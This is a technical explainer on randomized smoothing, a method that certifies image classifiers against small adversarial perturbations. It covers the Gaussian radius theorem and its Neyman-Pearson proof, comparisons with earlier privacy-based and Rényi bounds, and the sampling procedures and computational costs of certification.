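# Randomized Smoothing: Provable Guarantees of Robustness and Fairness for Neural Networks

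## What is a robustness certificate, and what is randomized smoothing?

Randomized smoothing is a method for building classifiers whose answers provably stay the same when someone slightly alters the input. It runs an existing model on many copies of the input, each with fresh random noise, and returns the most common answer. A larger majority guarantees the answer against larger alterations, and a short formula calculates how large an alteration the guarantee covers. Three research groups worked on that formula for image recognition in 2018 and 2019, each improving on the last.

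### Classifiers and adversarial perturbations

A classifier is a function f that assigns every input to one of a fixed list of classes. The input is a vector x of d numbers. For instance, a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, which give the red, green and blue intensity at each pixel. Most neural networks compute a score for every class and return the class with the highest score.

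Networks that classify ordinary photographs very well can fail on photographs that look the same to a person. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the discovery to two independent groups. Battista Biggio and others showed in 2013 that an attacker can evade a classifier by solving an optimisation problem to find how to change the input. Christian Szegedy and others found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and named the altered inputs adversarial examples. An input x′ is an adversarial example for x if it lies within some small distance of x and f(x′) ≠ f(x). The difference δ = x′ − x is the adversarial perturbation. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) reproduces two often-cited cases: a photograph of a panda that a network labels a gibbon after a change too faint to see, and a stop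 sign with stickers that can mislead a network, though any driver would still recognise it.

Random noise of the same magnitude hardly ever flips a prediction. As Brau and colleagues point out, perturbations that do so take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance. A network can therefore be reliable under random noise and still fail at some point very close to the input, and randomized smoothing exploits this difference.

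### Measuring the size of a change

The literature mostly uses four measures of the size of a change to an input. We can illustrate them with an image of four pixels, with intensities from 0 to 255, that we change by δ = (3, −4, 0, 12).

| Norm | What it measures | Size of (3, −4, 0, 12) |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | how many entries change | 3 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 3 + 4 + 0 + 12 = 19 |
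| L2 | straight-line distance | √(9 + 16 + 0 + 144) = 13 |
| L-infinity (L∞) | largest single change | 12 |

Strictly speaking L0 is not a norm, since doubling a change does not double its L0 size, but the name has stuck.

Limiting each measure allows different attacks. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, give a sticker in a camera's view as an example of a change that is small in L0, because it changes a few pixels by any amount and leaves the rest unchanged. A change in lighting can be small in L∞, because it changes every pixel but none by much. An L∞ limit of 12 would let all four pixels of the toy image change by 12. That change has an L2 size of 24, so a proof that covers L2 changes up to 13 would not cover it.

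Work on Gaussian smoothing mostly uses L2 distance, with pixel intensities rescaled to run from 0 to 1. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) explains that an L2 distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by the full 255, a hundred pixels by 25 each, or a thousand by 8 each.

### Empirical defences and certificates

An empirical defence is a way of building a model that has withstood the attacks people have tried on it. The best known is adversarial training, in which the developer searches for adversarial examples during training and adds them to the training data. The search is approximate and may miss the worst perturbations, so a good result means only that one particular search found no adversarial examples.

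That has repeatedly turned out to be weak evidence. Lecuyer and colleagues recall that researchers proposed model distillation (training a network on the output scores of another) as a robust defence, and a later attack broke it. Others argued that adversarial examples would hardly matter in the physical world because the slightest camera movement rotates and rescales the image, but then somebody built an attack that withstands both changes. Anderson and colleagues describe this pattern as an arms race.

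A robustness certificate is a proof that a classifier's prediction stays the same for every input in a stated set around x, called the perturbation set, whatever method an attacker uses. The set is usually a ball, meaning all inputs within a distance R of x in a given norm, and R is called the certified radius. For a two-class linear classifier f(x) = sign(w·x + b), the distance from x to the decision boundary is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂, so no L2 perturbation shorter than that can change the prediction.

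A certificate proves only that a prediction is stable. If the model mistakes a panda for a gibbon, the certificate guarantees that it will make the same mistake on all nearby images. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. No attack within that size can reduce accuracy on the test set below this figure. Lecuyer and colleagues also suggest that the operator of a deployed model might act only on predictions with a large enough radius and pass the rest to a person.

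A missing certificate does not show that an attack exists. Brau and colleagues stress that robustness and certifiability are independent. Aggressive data augmentation, for example, may produce a network that is hard to fool but whose robustness nobody can prove. A linear classifier always yields a certificate, but it may cover only tiny perturbations.

### Why large networks resisted proof

A deep network has no such simple distance formula. An exact verifier encodes the network and the perturbation set as constraints, and a solver searches the set for a point where the class changes. This problem is NP-complete for networks with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers by zero. Each unit can be on or off, so the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of units. Cohen and colleagues noted in 2019 that no exact method had gone beyond about 100,000 activations.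 Faster methods go through the network layer by layer and compute, at each layer, a simple shape that contains every output a perturbed input could produce there. If the whole final shape falls within one class, so do all the perturbed inputs. But each layer adds points to the shape that no perturbed input produces, and in a deep network the shape can overlap another class even when no perturbed input is assigned to it. Multiplying the layers' worst-case stretching factors (their Lipschitz constants) also gives bounds that are too loose. If twenty layers can each double a difference, the bound is about a million, even if no input reaches the worst case at every layer.

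These obstacles have shrunk since 2019 but remain. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call neural network verification an open problem. The competition's vision transformer benchmark uses deliberately shallow and narrow networks of 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, though the competition also includes one image classifier with 138 million parameters. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound to a billion parameters and beat earlier networks of this kind by 8% at a radius of 1 on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. However, such networks need a special architecture. In 2019, smoothing was the only certified defence shown to work on ImageNet at full resolution, and it worked with ordinary networks.

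### The smoothed classifier

Randomized smoothing avoids the analysis of the network altogether. It puts another classifier in the network's place, one about which proof is easy.

The original model f is the base classifier. Choose a noise level σ, and let ε be a vector of d independent random numbers, each from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g is then

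g(x) = argmax over classes c of P( f(x + ε) = c ),

that is, the class that f returns most often when noise falls on x. The probability of this winning class is the top-class probability, p_A.

A toy example with a single number as input shows the effect of the vote. Suppose f returns class A for every number below 10 and class B from 10 upwards, except for a defect between 4.0 and 4.1, where it also returns B. At x = 3.9, f returns A, but a shift of 0.15 changes the answer to B. With added noise of σ = 1, only about 4% of the noisy copies of 3.9 land in the defect, because it is narrow compared with the noise. The same is true of 4.05, so A wins the vote at both points with about 96%, even though f still has the defect.

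The certificate applies only to g, not to f. In the toy case, f has an adversarial example just 0.1 away from 3.9, while the 96% vote proves that g is constant within about 1.75 of 3.9. A certificate for g therefore gives no protection if f is deployed instead to save time. The two can disagree even at x itself, as they do at 4.05. They coincide only in special cases, such as a two-class linear classifier, which smoothing leaves unchanged.

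The definition treats f as a black box, so the proof doesn't depend on its architecture, size or activation functions. The base classifier does have to cope with noise, because g is right only where f, under noise, gives the correct class more often than any other. This noise is much larger than the perturbations that the certificate covers. Cohen and colleagues give the intuition that large random perturbations "drown out" small adversarial ones. Nobody can compute the probabilities exactly when f is a neural network, so in practice one estimates them from a sample of noisy copies of the input, and the guarantee holds with high probability instead of certainty.

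### Three proofs, each stronger than the last

By 2018, several groups had proposed similar techniques as empirical defences but had not proved any guarantees. The first guarantee came from privacy research. A randomised computation on a database is differentially private if changing one record can raise the probability of any result by at most a fixed factor, plus a small constant in the looser version. Lecuyer and colleagues treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records. If noise makes a network's scores differentially private in this sense, the same bound limits how much a small perturbation can change each class's average score.

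Suppose a perturbation can change each average score by at most a factor of 1.5, and the top class scores 0.70 and the runner-up 0.30. At worst, the top score falls to 0.70 / 1.5 ≈ 0.47 and the runner-up's rises to 0.30 × 1.5 = 0.45, so the prediction stays the same. This method, called PixelDP, produced the first certificates for a large ImageNet network, Google's Inception, with 60% certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.1. Ordinary accuracy fell by 8.5 percentage points.

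Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, replaced the privacy inequality with the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. They used the vote shares of the top two classes to calculate the minimum divergence needed to change which class leads. Under Gaussian noise, the L2 length of a perturbation limits how much divergence it can cause. If that limit is below the minimum, the prediction stays the same.

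Both guarantees were loose, meaning that the smoothed classifier was always more robust than they could show. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues derived a tight guarantee and gave the method its present name. They considered the most vulnerable base classifier consistent with the observed vote and computed the radius within which even its smoothed version keeps its answer. Nobody can prove a larger L2 radius from the vote shares alone. For a vote of 90% to 10% with σ = 1, the formula of Lecuyer and colleagues gives a radius of about 0.39, that of Li and colleagues 1.03, and the tight one 1.28.

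### The Gaussian distribution function and confidence bounds

The figure 1.28 is a value of a function that recurs throughout the subject. Let Z be a random number from the standard Gaussian distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The Gaussian distribution function Φ(z) is the probability that Z is at most z. So Φ(0) = 0.5, because half of the bell curve lies to the left of its centre, and Φ(1) ≈ 0.84. The inverse function Φ⁻¹ runs the other way, from a probability to a number of standard deviations:

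| p | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Φ⁻¹(p) | 0 | 0.25 | 1.28 | 2.33 | 3.09 |

With two classes, the tight radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A). It is zero when the vote is evenly split and grows without limit as p_A approaches 1, but the growth is slow. Going from 99% to 99.9% of the vote adds less than one σ.

Because p_A has to be estimated from a sample, the formula needs a cautious estimate. It uses a lower confidence bound, which is computed from the sample so that it rarely exceeds the true probability, say in one sample out of a thousand. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies vote for class A, this lower bound is about 0.87, and the certified radius at σ = 1 is about 1.1, compared with 1.28 if the formula used 0.9 directly. For the runner-up's share, the formula uses an upper confidence bound, which rarely falls below the true probability.

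Researchers have since extended the same construction from images to individual fairness, graphs, text and training data.

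## Why does a vote over noisy copies give a guarantee?

The noisy copies of an input x form a Gaussian cloud around it. Moving x by δ shifts the whole cloud by δ without changing its shape. If δ is short compared with the noise level σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily. The base classifier f returns the same class at a given point whichever cloud the point came from, so the vote shares can change only gradually as x moves, however abruptly f changes from one point to the next. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes smoothing as turning robustness into "a probability comparison under Gaussian shifts".

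### The radius theorem

Let A be the winning class at x, with top-class probability p_A, and let p_B be the vote share of the runner-up, B. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier g returns A at every point x + δ for which the L2 length of δ is less than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With only two classes, p_B equals 1 − p_A. The bell curve is symmetric, so Φ⁻¹(1 − p_A) = −Φ⁻¹(p_A), and the formula shortens to

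R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The short form is also valid with many classes, but it then groups all the classes other than A into one, which can only make the radius smaller. The table gives both forms for σ = 0.5.

| p_A | p_B | Full formula | Two-class form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.15 | no certificate |

The theorem holds for any f, even a random one, and it still holds if confidence bounds replace p_A and p_B. The radius is proportional to σ, but raising σ usually lowers p_A. If doubling σ from 0.25 to 0.5 cuts p_A from 0.99 to 0.8, the two-class radius falls from 0.58 to 0.42.

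### Finding the worst classifier

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. Let δ be a shift of length r. Class A wins at x + δ if f returns it for more than half of the noisy copies of x + δ. The proof uses only the fact that f returns A for a share p_A of the noisy copies of x. Many classifiers fit this description, and the shift reduces A's share of the vote far more for some than for others. The worst case is the classifier that fits the description and returns A least often for noisy copies of x + δ. If A keeps its majority even for that classifier, it keeps its majority for f too.

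To find it in a small example, suppose the input space has only four regions, and the shift changes the probability that a noisy copy lands in each as follows.

| Region | Probability before the shift | Probability after | Ratio, after to before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 |

Let p_A be 0.7. A classifier that returns A in regions 1, 3 and 4 gives A 70% of the vote before the shift and 80% after it. A classifier that returns A in regions 1 and 2 also gives A 70% before the shift, but only 30% after it. No classifier with the same starting vote does worse, because regions 1 and 2 have the lowest ratios and so make up the required 70% with the least probability after the shift.

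The guarantee relies on the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result about hypothesis testing that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933. A tester sees one sample and must decide whether it came from distribution X or distribution Y. The tester may wrongly answer Y in at most a fixed share of the cases where the truth is X. According to the lemma, the test that detects Y most often within this limit answers Y when the density of Y divided by the density of X at that sample exceeds some threshold.

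For smoothing, X is the distribution of noisy copies of x, and Y is the distribution of noisy copies of x + δ. We can treat f as a test for whether the input has been shifted, where the answer B means "shifted". If p_A = 0.8, this test gives a false alarm 20% of the time. The prediction changes only if the test detects the shift at least half of the time. The certificate is therefore a proof that no test with a 20% false-alarm rate can detect a shift this small at least half of the time.

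The lemma follows from an exchange argument. Let S be the set of points where the density ratio is at most t, with t chosen so that S has probability p_A before the shift. Any other classifier with the same p_A returns B on some part of S and A on a part outside S that has equal probability before the shift. The shift multiplies probability by at most t inside S and by more than t outside it. The exchange can therefore only raise the probability of A at x + δ, so the classifier that returns A exactly on S is the worst case.

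### From the half-space to the radius

For two Gaussian clouds with the same σ, the density ratio at a point z is

exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − r²/(2σ²) ).

The ratio depends on z only through δ·(z − x), which measures how far z lies from x in the direction of the shift. The ratio rises steadily in that direction and stays constant at right angles to it. The set S of points with a low ratio is therefore a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. The worst classifier returns A on the near side and B on the far side.

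This reduces a problem with thousands of dimensions to one. Let s be the distance of a noisy copy from x along the direction of δ. Around x, s is a Gaussian number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Suppose the boundary of the half-space lies at s = k. The probability of landing on the near side is then Φ(k/σ). This has to equal p_A, so

k = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Around x + δ, the number s has mean r instead of 0. The probability of landing on the near side is now

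Φ((k − r)/σ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ).

Since Φ(0) = 0.5, this exceeds one half exactly when Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ is positive, which gives the condition in the two-class theorem, r < σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.8, the boundary lies at k = 0.42. After a shift of 0.2, the worst classifier still returns A for 67% of the noisy copies. The share falls to 50% at a shift of 0.42 and to 36% at 0.6.

The calculation depends only on the length of δ, not its direction. A shift in another direction has a different half-space as its worst classifier, but the radius is the same. Gaussian noise therefore certifies a ball in L2 distance. The formula also doesn't depend on the number of input dimensions.

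### More than two classes

The two-class form requires A to hold more than half of the vote after the shift. With several classes A can win with less, as long as it stays ahead of every rival. The full proof therefore applies the lemma twice. The share of A falls at most to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), and the share of B rises at most to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). The prediction is safe as long as the lower limit for A is above the upper limit for B. Φ increases throughout, so we can compare the expressions inside it:

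Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ > Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ.

Solving for r gives the full formula. The factor of one half appears because A and B can move towards each other at the same time.

In the example with p_A = 0.6 and p_B = 0.1, both limits reach 30% at a radius of 0.38. The two-class form gives 0.13 because it stops at the radius where A could fall to 50%, even though no rival could be near 50% there. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* that the full formula can certify a prediction with less than half of the vote, as in the last row of the first table. They find the formula most useful at high noise levels, where votes spread over more classes.

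In practice, the two forms often nearly agree because, as Cohen and colleagues observed, the votes A does not receive typically go to a single runner-up. The short form also requires estimating only one probability, so they used it in their experiments.

### What "tight" means

Cohen and colleagues prove that their radius R is tight by showing that, for every shift longer than R, some base classifier with the given p_A and p_B has a smoothed version that changes its answer. The half-space from the proof is such a classifier. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.8 and δ is any shift of length 0.5, the half-space's boundary lies 0.42 from x in the direction of δ. This classifier returns A for 80% of the noisy copies of x but for only 44% of those of x + δ. Someone who knows only that f returns A for 80% of the noisy copies of x cannot rule out that f is this classifier, and so cannot certify x + δ.

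With more classes, the example needs two parallel boundaries. The classifier returns A on the near side of one and B on the far side of the other, and the remaining classes share the strip between them. There must be enough of these classes that none receives more votes at x than B.

A linear classifier attains the bound because its decision regions are half-spaces. Suppose x lies at distance D from the decision boundary of a two-class linear classifier. A noisy copy stays on the same side with probability p_A = Φ(D/σ), so the theorem gives R = σΦ⁻¹(Φ(D/σ)) = D for every noise level σ. A shift straight towards the boundary changes the prediction when it is only just longer than R.

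For any two-class base classifier that is not a half-space, the smoothed classifier is robust beyond R, because it does better than the worst case in every direction. In an extreme example from Cohen and colleagues, the base classifier takes a single number and returns B in an interval around zero and A everywhere else. With σ = 0.5 and an interval from −0.3 to 0.3, A receives about 55% of the vote at zero. Moving away from zero only reduces B's share, so the smoothed classifier returns A for every input. Yet the certified radius at zero is only 0.06, because a half-space with its boundary that close would give A the same 55%.

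A certificate is thus tight only relative to the information it uses. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (2022) defines a tight certificate as the best one obtainable from black-box knowledge of the prediction probability alone. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) compares such certificates with a "perfect" one, which uses the lowest probability that the actual classifier could reach under attack. The gap between them depends on f. The paper also considers certificates that collect votes under several noise distributions, whereas Cohen and colleagues use only the smoothing distribution. Each additional measurement rules out some of the classifiers that fit the original vote, possibly including the worst one. Delattre and colleagues derive a larger radius by adding a limit on how fast the base network's scores can change, but this requires an assumption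 about the network that the original theorem does not need.

### The same result as a limit on steepness

The theorem has a second derivation, which is shorter and explains why Φ⁻¹ appears at all. For each class c, let q_c(x) be the share of noisy copies of x that f assigns to c, and let

z_c(x) = Φ⁻¹(q_c(x)).

This expresses the share in standard deviations. A shift of length r changes z_c by at most r/σ, no matter how erratic f is, so z_c is Lipschitz with constant 1/σ.

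Class A leads class B by z_A − z_B. A shift of length r lowers z_A by at most r/σ and raises z_B by at most r/σ, so the lead shrinks by at most 2r/σ. Class A therefore stays ahead whenever r is less than R = (σ/2)(z_A − z_B).

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, prove the limit on the slope without hypothesis tests. Let u be a direction of length 1, and count f as 1 where it returns class c and 0 elsewhere. The slope of the share q_c in direction u is then the average of f(x + ε)·(ε·u)/σ² over the noise ε. Among all classifiers with a given share p, this average is greatest for the one that returns c on the copies furthest in direction u. Those copies again fill a half-space, and the slope there is φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). Multiplying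 these two slopes shows that the slope of Φ⁻¹(q_c) is at most 1/σ for any p.

A large majority is also harder to reduce than a small one. With σ = 0.5, a share of 50% can change at a rate of at most about 0.80 per unit of distance, while a share of 99% can change at a rate of at most about 0.05. Converting shares with Φ⁻¹ accounts for this difference exactly.

Bounding the slope of the share by a single constant gives a much weaker guarantee. Salman and colleagues first show that this slope is at most √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.80/σ. With this constant, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only 0.63σ. The smallest constant valid for all classifiers is half as large, which raises the maximum radius to 1.25σ. The bound on z_c does not limit the radius in this way.

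The limit on the slope holds for any function with values between 0 and 1, not only for votes. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) contains an early proof. It replaces the function's value with a biased coin toss, so that a value of 0.7 becomes an answer of 1 with probability 0.7. This leaves the average over the noise unchanged, and the Neyman-Pearson argument for yes-or-no answers still applies because it permits random classifiers.

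### What the two earlier bounds lose

For σ = 0.5, the next table compares the tight radius with the two earlier ones, which come from Lecuyer and colleagues' privacy argument and Li and colleagues' Rényi argument.

| p_A and p_B | Differential privacy | Rényi divergence | Tight radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.95 | 1.16 |
| 0.6 and 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.38 |

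All three methods compare the distribution of noisy copies of x with that of x + δ. The exact proof uses the ratio of the two densities at every point, whereas the earlier arguments first reduce the comparison to one or two numbers.

Write e^β for the factor in the definition of differential privacy and γ for the small constant. For every class c, the privacy argument requires that

P(f returns c at x) ≤ e^β · P(f returns c at x + δ) + γ,

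and the same with x and x + δ exchanged. If this holds, the prediction is safe whenever p_A > e^(2β)·p_B + γ(1 + e^β). A standard result on Gaussian noise then supplies a γ for each β and each length of shift. For the vote of 0.8 to 0.2, the best choice is β ≈ 0.6, which lets each probability change by a factor of about 1.8, with γ ≈ 0.05.

Much of the loss comes from the standard result, which gives a convenient but inexact formula for γ. For this shift and this β, the smallest γ that satisfies the inequality is about 0.0005, roughly a hundredth of the formula's value. The result also covers only β up to 1, which caps the certified radius at 0.57σ even for a unanimous vote. In addition, the same β and γ must hold for every possible set of points, although different pairs would give the best limits for A and for B.

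The Rényi divergence has an adjustable order α, here greater than 1. Between the two clouds, it equals αr²/(2σ²). Running f on the samples cannot increase the divergence, so the divergence between the votes at x and x + δ is also at most αr²/(2σ²). Li and colleagues compare this bound with the divergence needed to change the leading class.

The loss occurs when f reduces a whole noisy image to one label. At order 1.5, turning a vote of 80 to 20 into an even split takes a divergence of at least 0.34. With σ = 0.5, the two clouds reach this divergence at a shift that is also 0.34, so the certificate ends there. But no classifier can turn all of the divergence into a difference between the votes. Even the worst classifier's vote does not split evenly until the shift reaches 0.42, where the divergence is 0.53. In effect, the argument also covers pairs of distributions that have the same divergence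 but are not shifted copies of one Gaussian.

*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) describes a later certificate by Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and others, which replaces the set of shifted noise distributions with the larger set of all distributions within certain divergences of the original. The certificate becomes tight if it constrains every "hockey-stick" divergence at once. For a given β, this divergence is the smallest γ that makes the privacy inequality true. The full list of pairs (β, γ) therefore contains everything the exact proof needs, but computing with all of them is not feasible in general.

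*Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) uses a newer definition called f-differential privacy, which describes privacy by a curve. For each false-alarm rate a, the curve gives the lowest rate at which any test can miss the shift. For a shift of length r and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, this miss rate is Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) − r/σ). Setting a = 0.2, r = 0.42 and σ = 0.5 gives a miss rate of one half, which is the limit from the exact proof. Lyu and colleagues therefore recover the full radius of Cohen and colleagues. Earlier privacy-based proofs gave smaller radii because they summarised the curve by a single pair of numbers.

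The connection to privacy is also useful in practice because privacy theory has rules for computations in several steps. A model can process a noisy version of an input in one step and use the result to decide how to process another noisy version in the next. Lyu and colleagues prove that steps with noise levels σ₁, σ₂ and so on have the same certificate as one step with noise level σ, where 1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + …. For example, two steps at noise level 0.71 have the same certificate as one at 0.5, even if the second depends on the first.

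### A recipe for other guarantees

The Gaussian distribution enters the proof only through the density ratio, and the rest of the argument works for other kinds of noise and other kinds of input. Later variants of smoothing follow the same steps:

1. Choose a random way of altering the input, suited to the changes that the certificate should cover.
2. Fix one possible change, and sort all noisy inputs by how much more likely they are after the change than before it.
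3. Build the worst classifier by assigning A to the inputs with the lowest ratios until their original probability adds up to p_A.
4. Add up the probability of the same inputs after the change. If it exceeds one half, the prediction is safe against this change.
5. Repeat the calculation for every change in the perturbation set, or prove which one is worst.

The four regions from the earlier table show how this works when the noise has only a few possible outcomes. With p_A = 0.9, the worst classifier returns A in regions 1, 2 and 3. Their probability after the change is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.6, so the prediction is safe. With p_A = 0.8, regions 1 and 2 supply 0.7, and the worst classifier gets the remaining 0.1 from half of region 3 by answering at random there. The total after the change is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.45, so there is no certificate.

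Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) state the general principle in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*. A smoothing guarantee consists of a distance between two noise distributions and a limit on that distance, which depends on the size of the majority. The guarantee must hold for every function with two possible outputs, including an entire training procedure that takes a dataset, trains a model and returns its answer for one test input. Adding noise to the training data then protects that answer against changes to the training data.

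Sorting the noisy inputs can be difficult for complicated noise. Rosenfeld and colleagues give a fallback that works for any two distributions. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the limit of the Rényi divergence as α approaches 1. A two-class prediction with vote share p is safe if the divergence of the shifted noise from the original is at most −½ log(4p(1 − p)). For Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5, this gives a radius of 0.33 at p = 0.8 and 0.90 at p = 0.99. The exact radii are 0.42 and 1.16.

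## How is the guarantee computed, and what does it cost?

Cohen and colleagues use two sampling procedures to estimate the top-class probability p_A. PREDICT returns only a class, while CERTIFY returns a class and a radius. Either may abstain, returning no answer.

### PREDICT and CERTIFY

PREDICT needs the base classifier f, the input x, the noise level σ, a number of samples n and a permitted failure probability α.

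1. Add fresh Gaussian noise to n copies of x, run f on each, and count the votes for every class.
2. Take the two classes with the most votes and their counts, n_A and n_B.
3. Calculate how likely a fair coin would be to produce a split at least this uneven in n_A + n_B tosses.
4. If that probability is at most α, return the leading class. Otherwise abstain.

At α = 0.001, if two classes share 100 votes, the leader needs at least 67. If they share 1,000 votes, 553 are enough.

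CERTIFY has to measure the size of the majority as well.

1. Run f on a small number n₀ of noisy copies, and let A be the class with the most votes.
2. Run f on n fresh noisy copies, and count the votes for A.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p_A from this count.
4. If the bound is above one half, return A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

Step 3 normally uses the Clopper-Pearson bound, the value of p_A below which a count at least as high as the one observed would have a probability of at most α. Cohen and colleagues set n₀ = 100, n = 100,000 and α = 0.001. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies vote for A, the bound is 0.989 and the radius at σ = 1 is 2.29. If p_A were known to be 0.99, the radius would be 2.33. With 990 votes out of 1,000, the bound drops to 0.976 and the radius to 1.98.

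The two samples must be separate because the bound is valid only for a class chosen before the votes are counted. Suppose two classes each have a true share of almost exactly one half. If class A is chosen beforehand, the chance that its bound exceeds its true share is at most 0.001. If CERTIFY used one sample for both steps, it would always test whichever class got more votes in that sample, and the chance would be about 0.002.

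A wrong guess in step 1 does little harm. It usually leads to an abstention, because a class whose true share is one half or less passes step 4 with probability at most α.

### What the failure probability covers

α bounds the probability that one run of CERTIFY on one input returns a false certificate. The only randomness is in the noise drawn during that run. If the certificate is correct, no perturbation within the radius changes the smoothed prediction, even if an attacker chose it.

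The limit α on the probability of a false certificate applies to each input separately, so certifying 10,000 images at α = 0.001 may produce up to ten false certificates on average. Repeating the procedure after an abstention raises the limit for that input by another α each time.

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, but a user sees the output of PREDICT, which has a separate chance of up to α of returning a different class from g. PREDICT may also abstain on an altered input inside the certified radius, and an attacker can try to cause this.

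The output of f must also not depend on earlier calls, as Voráček and Hein (2022) point out in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*. A program that returns class 0 for its first million calls and class 1 afterwards would get a certificate for class 0 that soon became false.

### The ceiling that sampling sets

Even a model that returns A for every input gets only a finite radius. If all n votes go to A, the Clopper-Pearson bound is α^(1/n). For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, this is 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.81σ.

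| Unanimous votes | Lower bound on p_A | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999993 | 4.35σ |

Each tenfold increase in votes takes ten times as much computation and raises the ceiling by less than the one before. A stricter α lowers the ceiling only slightly, from 3.81σ to 3.74σ when α goes from 0.001 to 0.0001 at 100,000 votes. According to Cohen and colleagues, the ceiling is why their curves of certified accuracy fall gradually with the radius and then drop suddenly to zero.

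### The original cost

In 2019, CERTIFY running on one NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card took 15 seconds per image on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and 110 seconds per image on ImageNet. At that speed, certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take about 42 hours. Cohen and colleagues certified only 500 ImageNet images.

Prediction without a radius took far less time. PREDICT with 100 samples took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image at σ = 0.25. It abstained on 12% of the images, compared with 4% with 1,000 samples and 1% with 10,000.

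Certification is still slow despite faster hardware, partly because models have grown. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) timed the standard procedure on NVIDIA A100 cards in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*. It took 9.8 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 123.5 seconds per image on ImageNet, where they used a vision transformer.

### Stopping early

Much of this sampling is unnecessary if the user only wants to know whether the radius reaches some preset value r. For the radius to reach r, p_A must exceed Φ(r/σ), which is 0.69 for r = 0.5 and σ = 1. If p_A is 0.99, a few dozen votes should be enough to show that it exceeds 0.69. But the user cannot recompute the ordinary bound after every vote and stop as soon as it passes 0.69, because each additional check raises the probability that the bound will be too high at least once.

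Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, solves this with confidence sequences. A confidence sequence gives a new interval after every vote, and the probability that any of these intervals fails to contain p_A is at most α, so the user may stop sampling at any time.

One of his constructions uses an imaginary gambler. To test whether p could be the probability of a vote for A, the gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on each vote. A stake on A pays 1/p times its size if the vote is for A, and a stake against A pays 1/(1 − p) times its size if it is not. These odds are fair if p is the true probability. After H votes for A out of t, the gambler stakes the fraction (H + ½)/(t + 1) of the money on A and the rest against it. In a fair game, the probability that the money ever grows by a factor of 1/α is at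 most α. If it grows 1,000-fold, the procedure can therefore rule out p at α = 0.001.

If every vote goes to A, this method certifies r = 0.5 at σ = 1 after 25 votes. A test with a sample size fixed in advance would need 19, so being able to stop at any time requires six more votes.

On CIFAR-10, Voráček's betting method needed 531 votes on average to decide whether an image was robust at radius 0.5. An earlier adaptive method, which tries a few fixed sample sizes in turn, needed 1,976. At radius 2, the betting method averaged 2,130 votes and the earlier method 4,623. Lin and colleagues later found that the betting method took 24.9 seconds per ImageNet image, about a fifth of the standard procedure's time. Its certified accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the standard procedure's.

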